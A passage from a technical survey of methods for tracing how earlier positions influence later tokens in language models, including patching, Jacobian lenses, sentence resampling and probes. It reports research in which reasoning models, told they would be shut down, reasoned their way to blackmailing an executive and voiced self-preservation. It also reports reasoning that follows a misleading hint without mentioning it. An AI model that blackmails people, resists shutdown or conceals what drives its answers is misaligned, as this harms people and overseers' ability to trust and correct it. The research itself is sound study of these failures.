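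These tests covered neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads. Kramár and colleagues note an earlier suggestion that the approximation may be worse for whole layers or residual-stream states, where a patch makes a larger change. Lag curves usually start from a residual-stream state, so it is sensible to check the approximation with a few exact patches at different lags.

Later work has changed the gradient. *RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the local derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among its inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as the same product of activation difference and gradient, but with the gradient taken from a replacement model. This model computes the same outputs as the original and differs only in treating some quantities as constants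 in the backward pass. The aim is to match exact patching more closely than attribution patching does, with a similar amount of computation. If a rule holds the attention weights constant, the resulting lag curve will leave out any influence on where later heads attend, as in attribution graphs with frozen attention.

### Edges between positions

Attribution patching can also score an edge, the connection from one component's output to another's input. The score is the change in the first component's output times the gradient at the second component's input. Researchers have commonly summed each edge's scores over all token positions, which discards the information needed for a lag curve.

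In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation between positions affects the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They ranked the edges once by taking the absolute value of each score before adding up the positions, and once by adding the signed scores first, so that positive and negative scores could cancel. Of the top 1% of edges in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and 3.9% of the top edges changed. For the top 10% of edges, 12.1% differed between the two methods and 2.3% changed in the control.

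Summing scores across positions can also overrate an edge that has a small effect at many positions. Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between the two methods, versus 3.6% in the control.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already kept the positions separate in a study of Mamba, a state-space model. Their scores show where a connection matters, but not which earlier position the information came from. Position-aware edge attribution patching, the method of Haklay and colleagues, adds edges between positions within each attention head. For a head that reads position s from position t, it scores three edges:

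| Edge | What the method replaces | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The value at s, with the attention weights unchanged | The effect of different content at s |
| Key | The key at s, with the weights recalculated | The effect of s attracting more or less attention |
| Query | The query at t, only in its score with the key at s | The effect of t looking for something else at s |

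In each case, the method recalculates the head's output z at position t exactly and multiplies the change by the gradient:

> edge score = (z′ − z)ᵀ ∂Y/∂z

Suppose the earlier head, with scores of 10 and 0, has values of 1 and 0 at the two positions. A new key that lowers the first score to 0 changes the head's output by −0.5. Changing the first value to 0.8 instead changes the output by −0.2. The method therefore avoids the saturation error in the head it is scoring, but not in later heads.

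Each edge has a lag of t − s, so grouping the scores by lag would show how far back each head reads. Only the value and key edges describe influence from position s in that step, because the replaced query belongs to the reading position, although it may contain information that an earlier layer brought from s. A relay appears as a chain of several edges.

### Spans for texts of different lengths

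To combine scores from texts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can then both count as the subject. They calculate scores for individual tokens, add them up for each pair of spans and average the totals over the texts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the spans and assigned the tokens to them. The spans were better when the model also received a list of the tokens with the largest gradients. On one task, the list led the model to separate the first two digits of a starting year from the last two, as the human annotators had.

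Haklay and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B by keeping only the highest-scoring edges and checking whether the model still gave the same answers. Position-aware selections needed far fewer edges than those that ignored position. They needed orders of magnitude fewer for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to complete a later year.

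The spans must appear in the same order in every text, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse prompts that named Mary first separately from those that named John first. Spans also make lags less precise, since two spans may be 5 tokens apart in one text and 12 in another. And because the method adds signed scores within each pair of spans, some cancellation can return. For a lag curve, it would be better to store the token-level scores and use the spans only to match sources across texts.

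### The Jacobian lens

The methods so far estimate the effect of a particular replacement. A Jacobian is more general. It contains the derivative of every number in one vector with respect to every number in another, so multiplying it by any small change to a source state gives the estimated change at the reading position.

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method for interpreting internal states with an average of such matrices. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, they compute

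> J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t) over prompts, source positions t, and reading positions t′ ≥ t

The lens then multiplies a state by J(l) and applies the model's normal output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. On one question with the answer "red", the lens gave "color" in the earlier layers, then "Mars", and finally "red".

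The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, from text similar to what models see in training. With as few as ten prompts, the lens outperformed two older lenses at finding intermediate concepts. Removing the directions it identified also changed the model's predictions about twice as much on questions with several steps of reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the states one layer below the top as the targets because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

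Their code adds up the final states at all positions and takes the gradient of the sum, as does *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026). Because of causal masking, reading positions before the source contribute nothing. The remaining pairs of source and reading positions all have the same weight, so short lags count more because they have more pairs. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs, of which 128 have a lag of 0, 28 have a lag of 100, and half have a lag of 37 or less.

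The result is a single matrix per layer for all lags together, and nobody can recover the separate lags from it. The following invented responses to a change at the source, with equal weight on each lag, show what the average loses:

| Response | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
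| Alternating | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The first three responses have the same average, and the fourth disappears even though it is the strongest.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues tested a present-only lens, which uses only the source position (t′ = t), and a future-only lens, which uses only later positions (t′ > t). This separates a lag of 0 from all other lags. The different versions performed about equally well at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The test measured which words a lens finds, not how far their effect reaches, so the result does not show that influence is similar at all lags. Another version blocked gradients through queries and keys, which sometimes made the lens directions more causally effective. Like other methods that freeze attention, however, it would be a poor basis for a lag curve.

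### Keeping the lags separate

A lag-resolved lens would compute a separate matrix for each lag:

> J(l, k) = average of ∂h(L, t + k)/∂h(l, t) over prompts and source positions t

The gradient of a sum over positions no longer works, because it combines effects at different lags. Each reading position needs its own set of backward passes, so a 128-token prompt takes up to 128 times as many passes as the summed gradient would.

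It is much cheaper to follow one direction v in the source state, such as the difference between the "Anna" and "David" states. Software can carry the derivative forward from the source, in a calculation known as a Jacobian–vector product, and obtain the response at every later position in one pass. The lag curve is then the average length of the response at each lag:

> s(k) = average of ‖ ∂h(L, t + k)/∂h(l, t) × v ‖

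The length of the change in the later state has to be computed for each prompt before averaging across prompts. If the change at the source pushes the later state in opposite directions on two prompts, averaging the vectors first can give zero even though the influence is strong on both.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define a Jacobian for each lag from 1 upwards. They show that averaging over lags keeps only the zero-frequency part of the response, which stays constant from token to token. Responses that change direction rapidly cancel out.

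The proposed family of lenses for other frequencies multiplies the Jacobian at lag k by e^(−iωk) before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary average. Setting it to π reverses the sign at every odd lag, which turns the alternating response in the table above into a constant −4 and makes the steady response average to zero.

To test this, Ostrow and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from three hidden processes. Each process moved around a ring of eight states at an average of 0, 2 or 4 states per token. A process that moves 4 states is on the opposite side of the ring after each token, so the influence of an observation alternates in sign. The ordinary lens ranked the slowest process first and the fastest last in every training run at one layer and in all but one at the other. Changing ω made the process with the matching speed more prominent, though they report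 this for only one training run.

They also measured lag coherence in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For a direction v, lag coherence is the length of the average response over lags divided by the average length of the responses, with both also averaged over texts. They used lags of 1 to 128 and skipped the first 16 tokens when fitting the lens to avoid attention sinks. In all four models, the main directions of the lens had higher lag coherence than random directions.

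Lag coherence measures how consistently a response keeps its direction across lags, so a high value is not evidence that the influence lasts. In the table of invented responses, the brief, steady and delayed responses all have a lag coherence of 1 because none of them changes direction, while the alternating response has a lag coherence of 0. Ostrow and colleagues already computed the response at each of the 128 lags to calculate lag coherence. Plotting the length of these responses against lag, before averaging them, would give a lag curve that shows how quickly the influence fades.

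Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians at a lag of one token in each model and found that their average had quite different properties from the individual matrices. A lag-resolved lens that averages over texts would therefore describe what is common to many texts, and could be misleading about any one of them.

### Jacobian Scopes

For a single text, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score the influence of every input token on one prediction. If y is the final state at the reading position and x(t) is the embedding of the token at position t, the score is

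> influence(t) = ‖ vᵀ ∂y/∂x(t) ‖

The vector v selects the aspect of the prediction to explain. The Semantic Scope uses the output direction of a chosen token and measures influence on that token's logit. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole probability distribution. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.

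One backward pass gives the scores for all input positions. Plotting them against distance to the reading position shows how influence varies with lag for a single prediction. Unlike the Jacobian lens, this method keeps every lag separate and does not average over texts. It only measures influence from the input layer, but applying the same formula to h(l, t) would extend it to higher layers.

The scores also differ from attribution patching because they use no replacement value. They give the largest effect that a small change of fixed size could have, whether or not any real text would produce that change. They have no sign, so they do not show whether a token raised or lowered the logit. Input × gradient, an older method that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, is closer to attribution patching. It estimates the effect of replacing an embedding with zeros, but with the sign reversed.

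Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. On six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, it fell much more than when random tokens were replaced, and the Fisher and Temperature Scopes usually did at least as well as the older gradient methods. The scores can therefore identify influential tokens even when the intervention is large. A lag curve would also require the scores to be proportional to the true effects, which this test does not establish.

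The shape of the curve depended strongly on the text. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a series of numbers from a chaotic system, the Temperature Scope was high at earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, where past patterns do not help predict the next number, influence came mainly from recent numbers. Averaging over both kinds of text would hide the peaks found in the chaotic series. The first few tokens of the random walk also had raised scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. A gradient-based lag curve can therefore have the same misleading rise at the longest lags as one from patching.

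## Influence that travels through generated text

When a model generates text freely, an internal change can affect later positions through the tokens the model generates as well as through the KV cache. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) reviews research on models that reason in writing and reports that a single token, chosen where the model is uncertain, can change the later reasoning and the final answer. The effect of a small internal change can therefore grow with lag, whereas Xiang found that the difference between two prompts' states shrinks when the same text follows both.

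### Differences that stay hidden until a token changes

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. They added tiny random vectors to a prompt's embeddings and compared pairs of runs that differed only in these vectors. The model always chose the most likely token.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same text and differed only in their internal states. This difference sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the distance between the states grew quickly and then levelled off.

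Researchers who study chaotic systems often describe such a distance as growing exponentially. An exponential curve fitted poorly here because the distance jumped, so Jaca and colleagues also used the first-divergence time, the number of generated tokens until the two runs first choose different ones. Researchers can record this number in any patching experiment with free generation. The whole effect travels through the cache until the first different token, after which the generated text can also contribute.

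If the model always picks the most likely token, an internal change alters the text only when it closes the gap between the top two logits. The first-divergence time therefore depends on both the size of the internal change and when the top two logits are next nearly tied.

Jaca and colleagues also limited attention to the most recent tokens and varied the size of this window:

| Window | Result | Their explanation |
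|---|---|---|
| One token | No divergence | Nothing can pass between positions |
| Very small | Almost immediate divergence | The altered tokens dominate what the model reads |
| Intermediate | No divergence | The altered prompt leaves the window before any token changes |
| Large | Delayed divergence | The altered prompt stays within reach |

The explanation for intermediate windows is incomplete. Relays through the first generated tokens could still carry the change beyond the window, so they must have been too weak to change a token. The vectors in this test also had a length of 0.0001, below the range of 0.00025 to 0.0005 that Jaca and colleagues otherwise used to avoid 16-bit rounding noise. The non-monotonic pattern is plausible, but it needs testing with larger changes and in models trained with a window.

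### Why one divergent continuation is weak evidence

When a program samples tokens at random, two runs of the same model on the same prompt usually diverge without any intervention. Even without random sampling, rounding errors can change the text, as in Lorup's experiments. A different continuation after a patch therefore does not show that the information in the patched state caused the difference.

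Using the same random seed in both runs removes some of the noise. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "Wait" from 30% to 31%, and "So" is the only alternative. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Wait" if the number is below that run's probability of "Wait". With a shared number, the two runs differ only if it falls between 0.30 and 0.31, which happens 1% of the time. With separate numbers, the runs differ 42% of the time.

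Shared seeds help only until the texts diverge. If each token has a 1% chance of differing, 63% of pairs will have diverged after 100 tokens. Once a pair diverges, the program applies the same random numbers to different texts, and the two runs vary almost independently.

The remedy is to compare many continuations with and without the change. With 100 in each condition and an answer that appears about half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so an effect has to reach roughly 14 points to stand out. KL divergence has a further problem, because it is never negative and noise pushes it upwards. If both conditions have the same true distribution over m reasonably common answers, the expected estimate from n continuations in each is about

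> (m − 1) / n

This gives 0.03 for four answers and 100 continuations. Splitting the unmodified continuations into two groups and comparing them gives a baseline for this noise. More continuations of one prompt make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but only more prompts can show whether the effect is general.

### Splitting the effect between cache and text

To separate the two routes, an experimenter can take one text from the original run and one from the changed run. The model then processes each text twice, once with the internal change and once without it, which gives four measurements of the same output:

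| | Original text | Text from the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Cache built without the change | M₀₀ | M₀₁ |
| Cache built with the change | M₁₀ | M₁₁ |

The total effect is M₁₁ − M₀₀, which splits into a text effect and a cache effect:

> M₁₁ − M₀₀ = (M₀₁ − M₀₀) + (M₁₁ − M₀₁)

The experimenter has to rebuild the cache for each text to avoid mismatched states like those in the persona swaps of Sun and colleagues.

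The cache effect on the original text is M₁₀ − M₀₀, which may differ from the effect on the new text. If M₀₀ = 0, M₀₁ = 0.5, M₁₀ = 0.2 and M₁₁ = 1.0, the cache effect is 0.2 on the original text and 0.5 on the new text. The difference of 0.3 is the interaction. It could arise if the new text contains a word that causes the model to attend to the changed state. If the new text instead already contains the information in the cache, the cache may add little, which would make the interaction negative. Reporting all four values is clearer than dividing the interaction between the two routes.

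Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured both versions of the cache effect in seven open models. In each session, the model described two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each. During the turns about one zone, they added a vector to the residual stream in the middle layer. The vector pointed from the average state on passages about unpleasant experiences towards the average state on passages about pleasant ones. They then stopped adding it and asked the model to choose a zone. They measured the log-probability of the zone described while the vector was added, minus that of the other zone.

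In one design, Berg and Kaiser added the vector while the model wrote its descriptions, which made the descriptions more positive. When the model processed the same text again without the vector, its choice still shifted towards that zone, so the text had an effect by itself. The original cache usually shifted the choice further, by M₁₁ − M₀₁. In the other design, the model wrote all descriptions without the vector, and Berg and Kaiser added it only while building the cache, to measure M₁₀ − M₀₀.

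In OLMo-2-32B, the text and cache effects both grew with the strength of the vector (300 sessions in the first design, 160 in the second). Random vectors of the same length had effects centred near zero. The cache effect was robust in five of the seven models. The two designs gave similar estimates of the cache effect, differing detectably in three models, by 11–16% of the effect. The interaction was therefore small on this task.

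The two routes can also work against each other. When Berg and Kaiser took the more positive descriptions and rebuilt the cache with the opposite vector, the model's preference could reverse. In another session, with fixed text, the vector raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, but the model chose Zone W6 either way.

These figures combine effects at many lags because the vector was present throughout six turns. To measure a lag curve, the experimenter should make a single change. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) notes that the effects of a vector added at every generation step can compound, and that a one-time change to the prompt's cache avoids this.

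### Transplanting and editing the text

An experimenter can measure M₀₁ without access to the model's internal states by moving text from one prompt to another. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first few sentences of that text after it, and sampled 100 continuations.

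The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were transplanted. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The text can therefore carry a bias towards an answer even when it never mentions the hint. However, all the selected texts had ended in the hinted answer, and a text that reached the same answer without a hint might have a similar effect. Estimating how much of the hint's effect travels through the text would require transplanting a random sample of the texts written with the hint.

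*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates the direct effect of a hint toward one answer and its indirect effect through the written reasoning. Reasoning that did not mention the hint still carried part of its effect. The indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct one. This happened more often for the drop in the probability of the other answers than for the rise in the probability of the hinted answer.

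Changing a single number in the text can also affect later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers replaced intermediate results in written calculations. After one such change in a multiplication, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, as they had predicted.

Influence through generated text makes patches in free generation harder to interpret. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes moving single states from written reasoning about a maths problem into a run where the model was meant to answer directly. Some patches led to correct answers, even when the original reasoning was wrong. States at verbs and names more often led the model to write correct reasoning, while states at mathematical tokens tended to produce a nearly immediate answer, which was rarely right.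 A successful patch may therefore have supplied part of the solution, or only prompted the model to find it by reasoning in writing. Running the model on the new text without the patch would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Resampling sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a reasoning text influence what follows. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. From 1,000 competition maths problems, they selected ten that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

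To measure the influence of a sentence S, they used the following procedure:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, sample 100 continuations and record the final answers.
2. Remove S, let the model write a new sentence in its place, and sample 100 continuations in the same way.
3. From the second group, keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from S.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the final answers in the two groups.

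A separate model judged similarity in meaning, and the cut-off was the median of all pairs. Without this filter, a sentence could appear unimportant only because the model under study had rephrased it. But if fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter, the estimate becomes unreliable.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the final answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. This is probably because calculations bring the model closer to a result that earlier sentences had already made likely.

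In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied the number of hexadecimal digits, five, by four and got 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer of 19. The share of correct continuations rose sharply at this sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the change, because it had not yet done the conversion.

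Resampling can also produce something close to a lag curve. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much one sentence changes the probability that a sentence similar to a given later one appears. In a problem about page numbers, the plan to count the fours in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's", four sentences later, by 0.39. This lag is measured in sentences of the original solution, not tokens in each continuation, because the continuations differ in length.

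### Receiver heads and attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures based on attention. For the first, they averaged each head's attention weights over the tokens in each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. A head's concentration in one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its concentration in the other half. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

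An ablation experiment tested whether receiver heads matter by removing heads while the model solved 32 problems 16 times each. Accuracy was 64.1% with all 1,920 heads. It fell to 27.7% without the top 512 receiver heads, and to 37.3% without 512 control heads from the same layers. Removing 256 heads gave closer results, with 48.8% accuracy without receiver heads and 52.7% without control heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference was clear only when about a quarter of the model's heads were removed.

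The other measure, attention suppression, blocks attention to one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head. The text stays fixed, and the effect on each later sentence is the average log KL divergence between its token predictions with and without suppression. Bogdan and colleagues describe this as the direct effect of one sentence on another, and it is direct in the sense that the sentences in between do not change. But because no later token can attend to the suppressed sentence, the method removes influence relayed through the tokens in between as well as direct influence.

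The three measures agreed only weakly:

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and suppression, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Resampling and suppression, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and receiver heads | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Resampling correlated positively with suppression in 19 of the 20 solutions and with receiver heads in 18. High correlations would be surprising, because resampling includes effects through new text and suppression excludes them. Sampling noise lowers the correlations further. The results support a general tendency for the measures to agree, but they do not justify using attention in place of resampling to study a particular sentence.

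Bogdan and colleagues describe several limitations. Their methods do not fully account for later sentences with more than one sufficient cause, and they did not formally study how models correct errors. Suppression makes the model process a combination of states it would not normally encounter. Receiver-head scores also depend on a sentence's position, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention but are closer to the sentences that attend to them. The problems were chosen because the model's success on them was uncertain, so single sentences may matter less on easier or harder problems.

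### Ideas that return after removal

If the model writes the removed idea again a few sentences later, resampling one sentence underestimates the idea's influence. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it reappeared. They define its resilience as the number of removals needed before it stops reappearing. They then measured the effect on the outcome using only continuations where the idea never reappeared.

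They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario. Each model managed a company's email, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and found evidence of his affair. From each model, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The simpler resampling measure had shown similar importance for all types of sentence.

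Selecting continuations that leave out an idea can introduce bias, because those continuations may differ in other ways too. For example, the model may never return to a plan because it generated an alternative early on. Outcomes in the selected runs may therefore differ from the effect of removing the idea alone.

Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, among other themes. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or contexts, barely changed the rate of blackmail on average. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some themes reduced blackmail by up to 100%. About a quarter of the sentences from elsewhere had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of the model's own. An unnatural edit can therefore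 lead researchers to underestimate the influence of text.

### Removing sentences under fixed text

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence solution 100 times takes 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs about one forward pass per sentence. It removes each sentence in turn, keeps the rest of the text, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in every later sentence. A linear model then estimates how much each earlier sentence contributes. If the experimenter removes only one sentence at a time and adds no penalty on large coefficients, each contribution is the drop in log-probability from removing that sentence.

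Wei and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed sentences in order of their scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On a set of school maths problems, the new method scored up to 15–30% higher than attention suppression, depending on the model. This comparison favours methods that remove text, because the test also removes text.

The result shows how much a sentence supports the later text that the model actually wrote. Unlike resampling, it doesn't show what the model would have written without that sentence. If a calculation gives 419,430 and the next sentence repeats the number, removing the calculation may hardly affect later predictions, even though the number would never have appeared without it.

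### Tracing attribution back through generated tokens

Recursive attribution addresses this problem by following influence through the intermediate text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph in which each generated token receives shares of influence from the prompt and from earlier generated tokens. The shares add up to one. If W(j, i) is the share of token j that comes directly from token i, the total share is

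> T(j, i) = W(j, i) + Σ W(j, m) T(m, i), with the sum over all generated tokens m between i and j

Suppose an answer depends 10% on a fact in the prompt and 90% on an intermediate result, which itself depends 80% on the same fact. The fact's direct share is only 0.1, but its total share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Walker and Ewetz report that including these indirect paths improved the accuracy of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average.

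*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, which is over 130 times faster than earlier methods and gives better results after just one step back through the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies this kind of tracing to models that reason about images. *DeltaTrace* (2026) separates positive from negative contributions, which methods that assign only positive shares adding up to one cannot do. On Qwen3.5-9B, it outperformed FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another.

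*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through the turns of a conversation. With two of the scoring methods tested, recursion raised the accuracy of the recovered links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points. It also raised the share of true source turns two steps back that received any score from under 20% to over 50%. But recursion also helped a scorer that compared only the meaning of the turns and used no information from inside the model. On one dataset, the share of true sources this scorer found rose from 39.8% to 76.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the structure of the conversations. Finding the right source turn also does not show how strongly that turn influenced the model.

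Like sentence removal, recursive attribution explains a text that already exists. Even if an intermediate token has a high share, the answer might not change without it, because the model might have written an equivalent token instead. Resampling from that token's position can test whether the answer would change, at least for the few tokens with the highest shares.

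## States that predict later tokens without causing them

A state can contain information about a later token without influencing it. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from another model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the state and the later token are correlated, but changing the state might not change the token.

### Probes and transplants in Future Lens

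*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single state in GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York", and the question was whether the state at "in" already contains "York".

Pal and colleagues trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens to predict either a later token or the top-layer state from which GPT-J would compute it.

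In the other approach, the researchers took the state at "in" and inserted it at the same layer in the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model predicted "York". In a stronger version, they replaced the prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the right continuation.

With the learned prompt, the model predicted the token after next correctly in over 48% of cases at the best layer. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens reached 20.1%. At layer 14, accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 29% for the probes and from 23% to 52% for the learned prompt, depending on the type of token.

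Only the transplant is an intervention. It can reveal an effect at a lag of one token, but in a context trained to produce that effect. In the original sentence, the model can still attend to "Madison Square Garden" and may not need the information at "in". The word "New" alone also makes "York" likely. Inserting a state from an unrelated text before the same "New" would show how much the original state adds to the probability of "York".

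The accuracy figures are probably too high for ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence in that token was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%.

### When a probe succeeds and an intervention fails

An earlier token can be a common driver, influencing both a state and a later output. Suppose a name early in a story sets a number a to 1 or −1. A later state s copies a, and the output y also copies a, without reading s. A probe on s then predicts y perfectly, but changing s has no effect on y.

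Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also compared a probe with an intervention on the same task. Several models read the first sentence of a children's story and added a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced the states at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and usually the original animal did not change. Because the patch covered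 every layer, it cannot have missed a relevant state at that token. However, other prompt tokens may have held copies of the information.

The rhyme experiments showed the same contrast between decoding and patching at the newline in two of the largest models. On ordinary text, probes that Ma and Rui trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. How far ahead later tokens can be predicted also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about later tokens faded steadily on sequences from a formal grammar but stayed comparatively high on path-finding problems.

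Much of what a probe finds may also be obvious from the text so far. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and used probes to predict the types of upcoming events, such as a change in a relationship. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline based on how common each event type was. But compared with predictors that saw only the text, they were clearly better for just the next event.

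Jung and colleagues then added a probe's direction for social events to the model's states at every generation step. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering changed the share of social events as intended. It did not do so in a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, the model whose probes had been most accurate. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which model steering would affect. The OLMo result also does not measure the lag between a change in the states and its effect, because the steering continued throughout the story.

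Information about a later word can also influence an earlier one. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B has active features for "accountant" before it writes "an". In examples that required "an", Hanna and Ameisen found that removing such features lowered the probability of the correct article. Multiplying the features by five raised that probability in examples where the models had failed. The features represent a word two tokens ahead, but the measured effect was on the next token. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore treats encoding a future token and influencing it as separate conditions, and calls a feature part of a plan only if it meets both.

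### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for why a state contains information that is useful at later positions:

- **Pre-caching:** training has led the model to compute the information for later use, even if it does not help to predict the next token.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the information helps to predict the next token and happens to be useful later as well.

The two explanations differ in why the information is there, but both allow for real delayed influence, because later positions may read it.

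Pre-caching can arise because training adds up the losses at all positions. If θ(t) stands for the model's parameters as used at position t, and ℓ(t + k) is the loss on the prediction made at position t + k, the gradient for the whole text is

> Σ ∂ℓ(t + k)/∂θ(t), with the sum over all positions t and lags k ≥ 0

The terms with k = 0 improve the prediction at t. The terms with k > 0 reward computation at t that helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the k > 0 terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but later losses no longer shape what those states contain. The myopia gap is how much worse this model performs than a normally trained one.

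The gap was very large on the synthetic task, where some answers were sums of sines from the ten preceding positions. The table shows the error, scaled by how often the answer was such a sum. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26.

| Share of positions that need the sum | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
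| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

At a share of 1%, a given sine is not needed at any of the next ten positions about 90% of the time, but the normally trained model still learned to compute the sines in advance.

The gap between normal and myopic training was much smaller on language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. Without access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token while it read past states from the normal model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seemed to raise the normal model's loss by only about 0.02.

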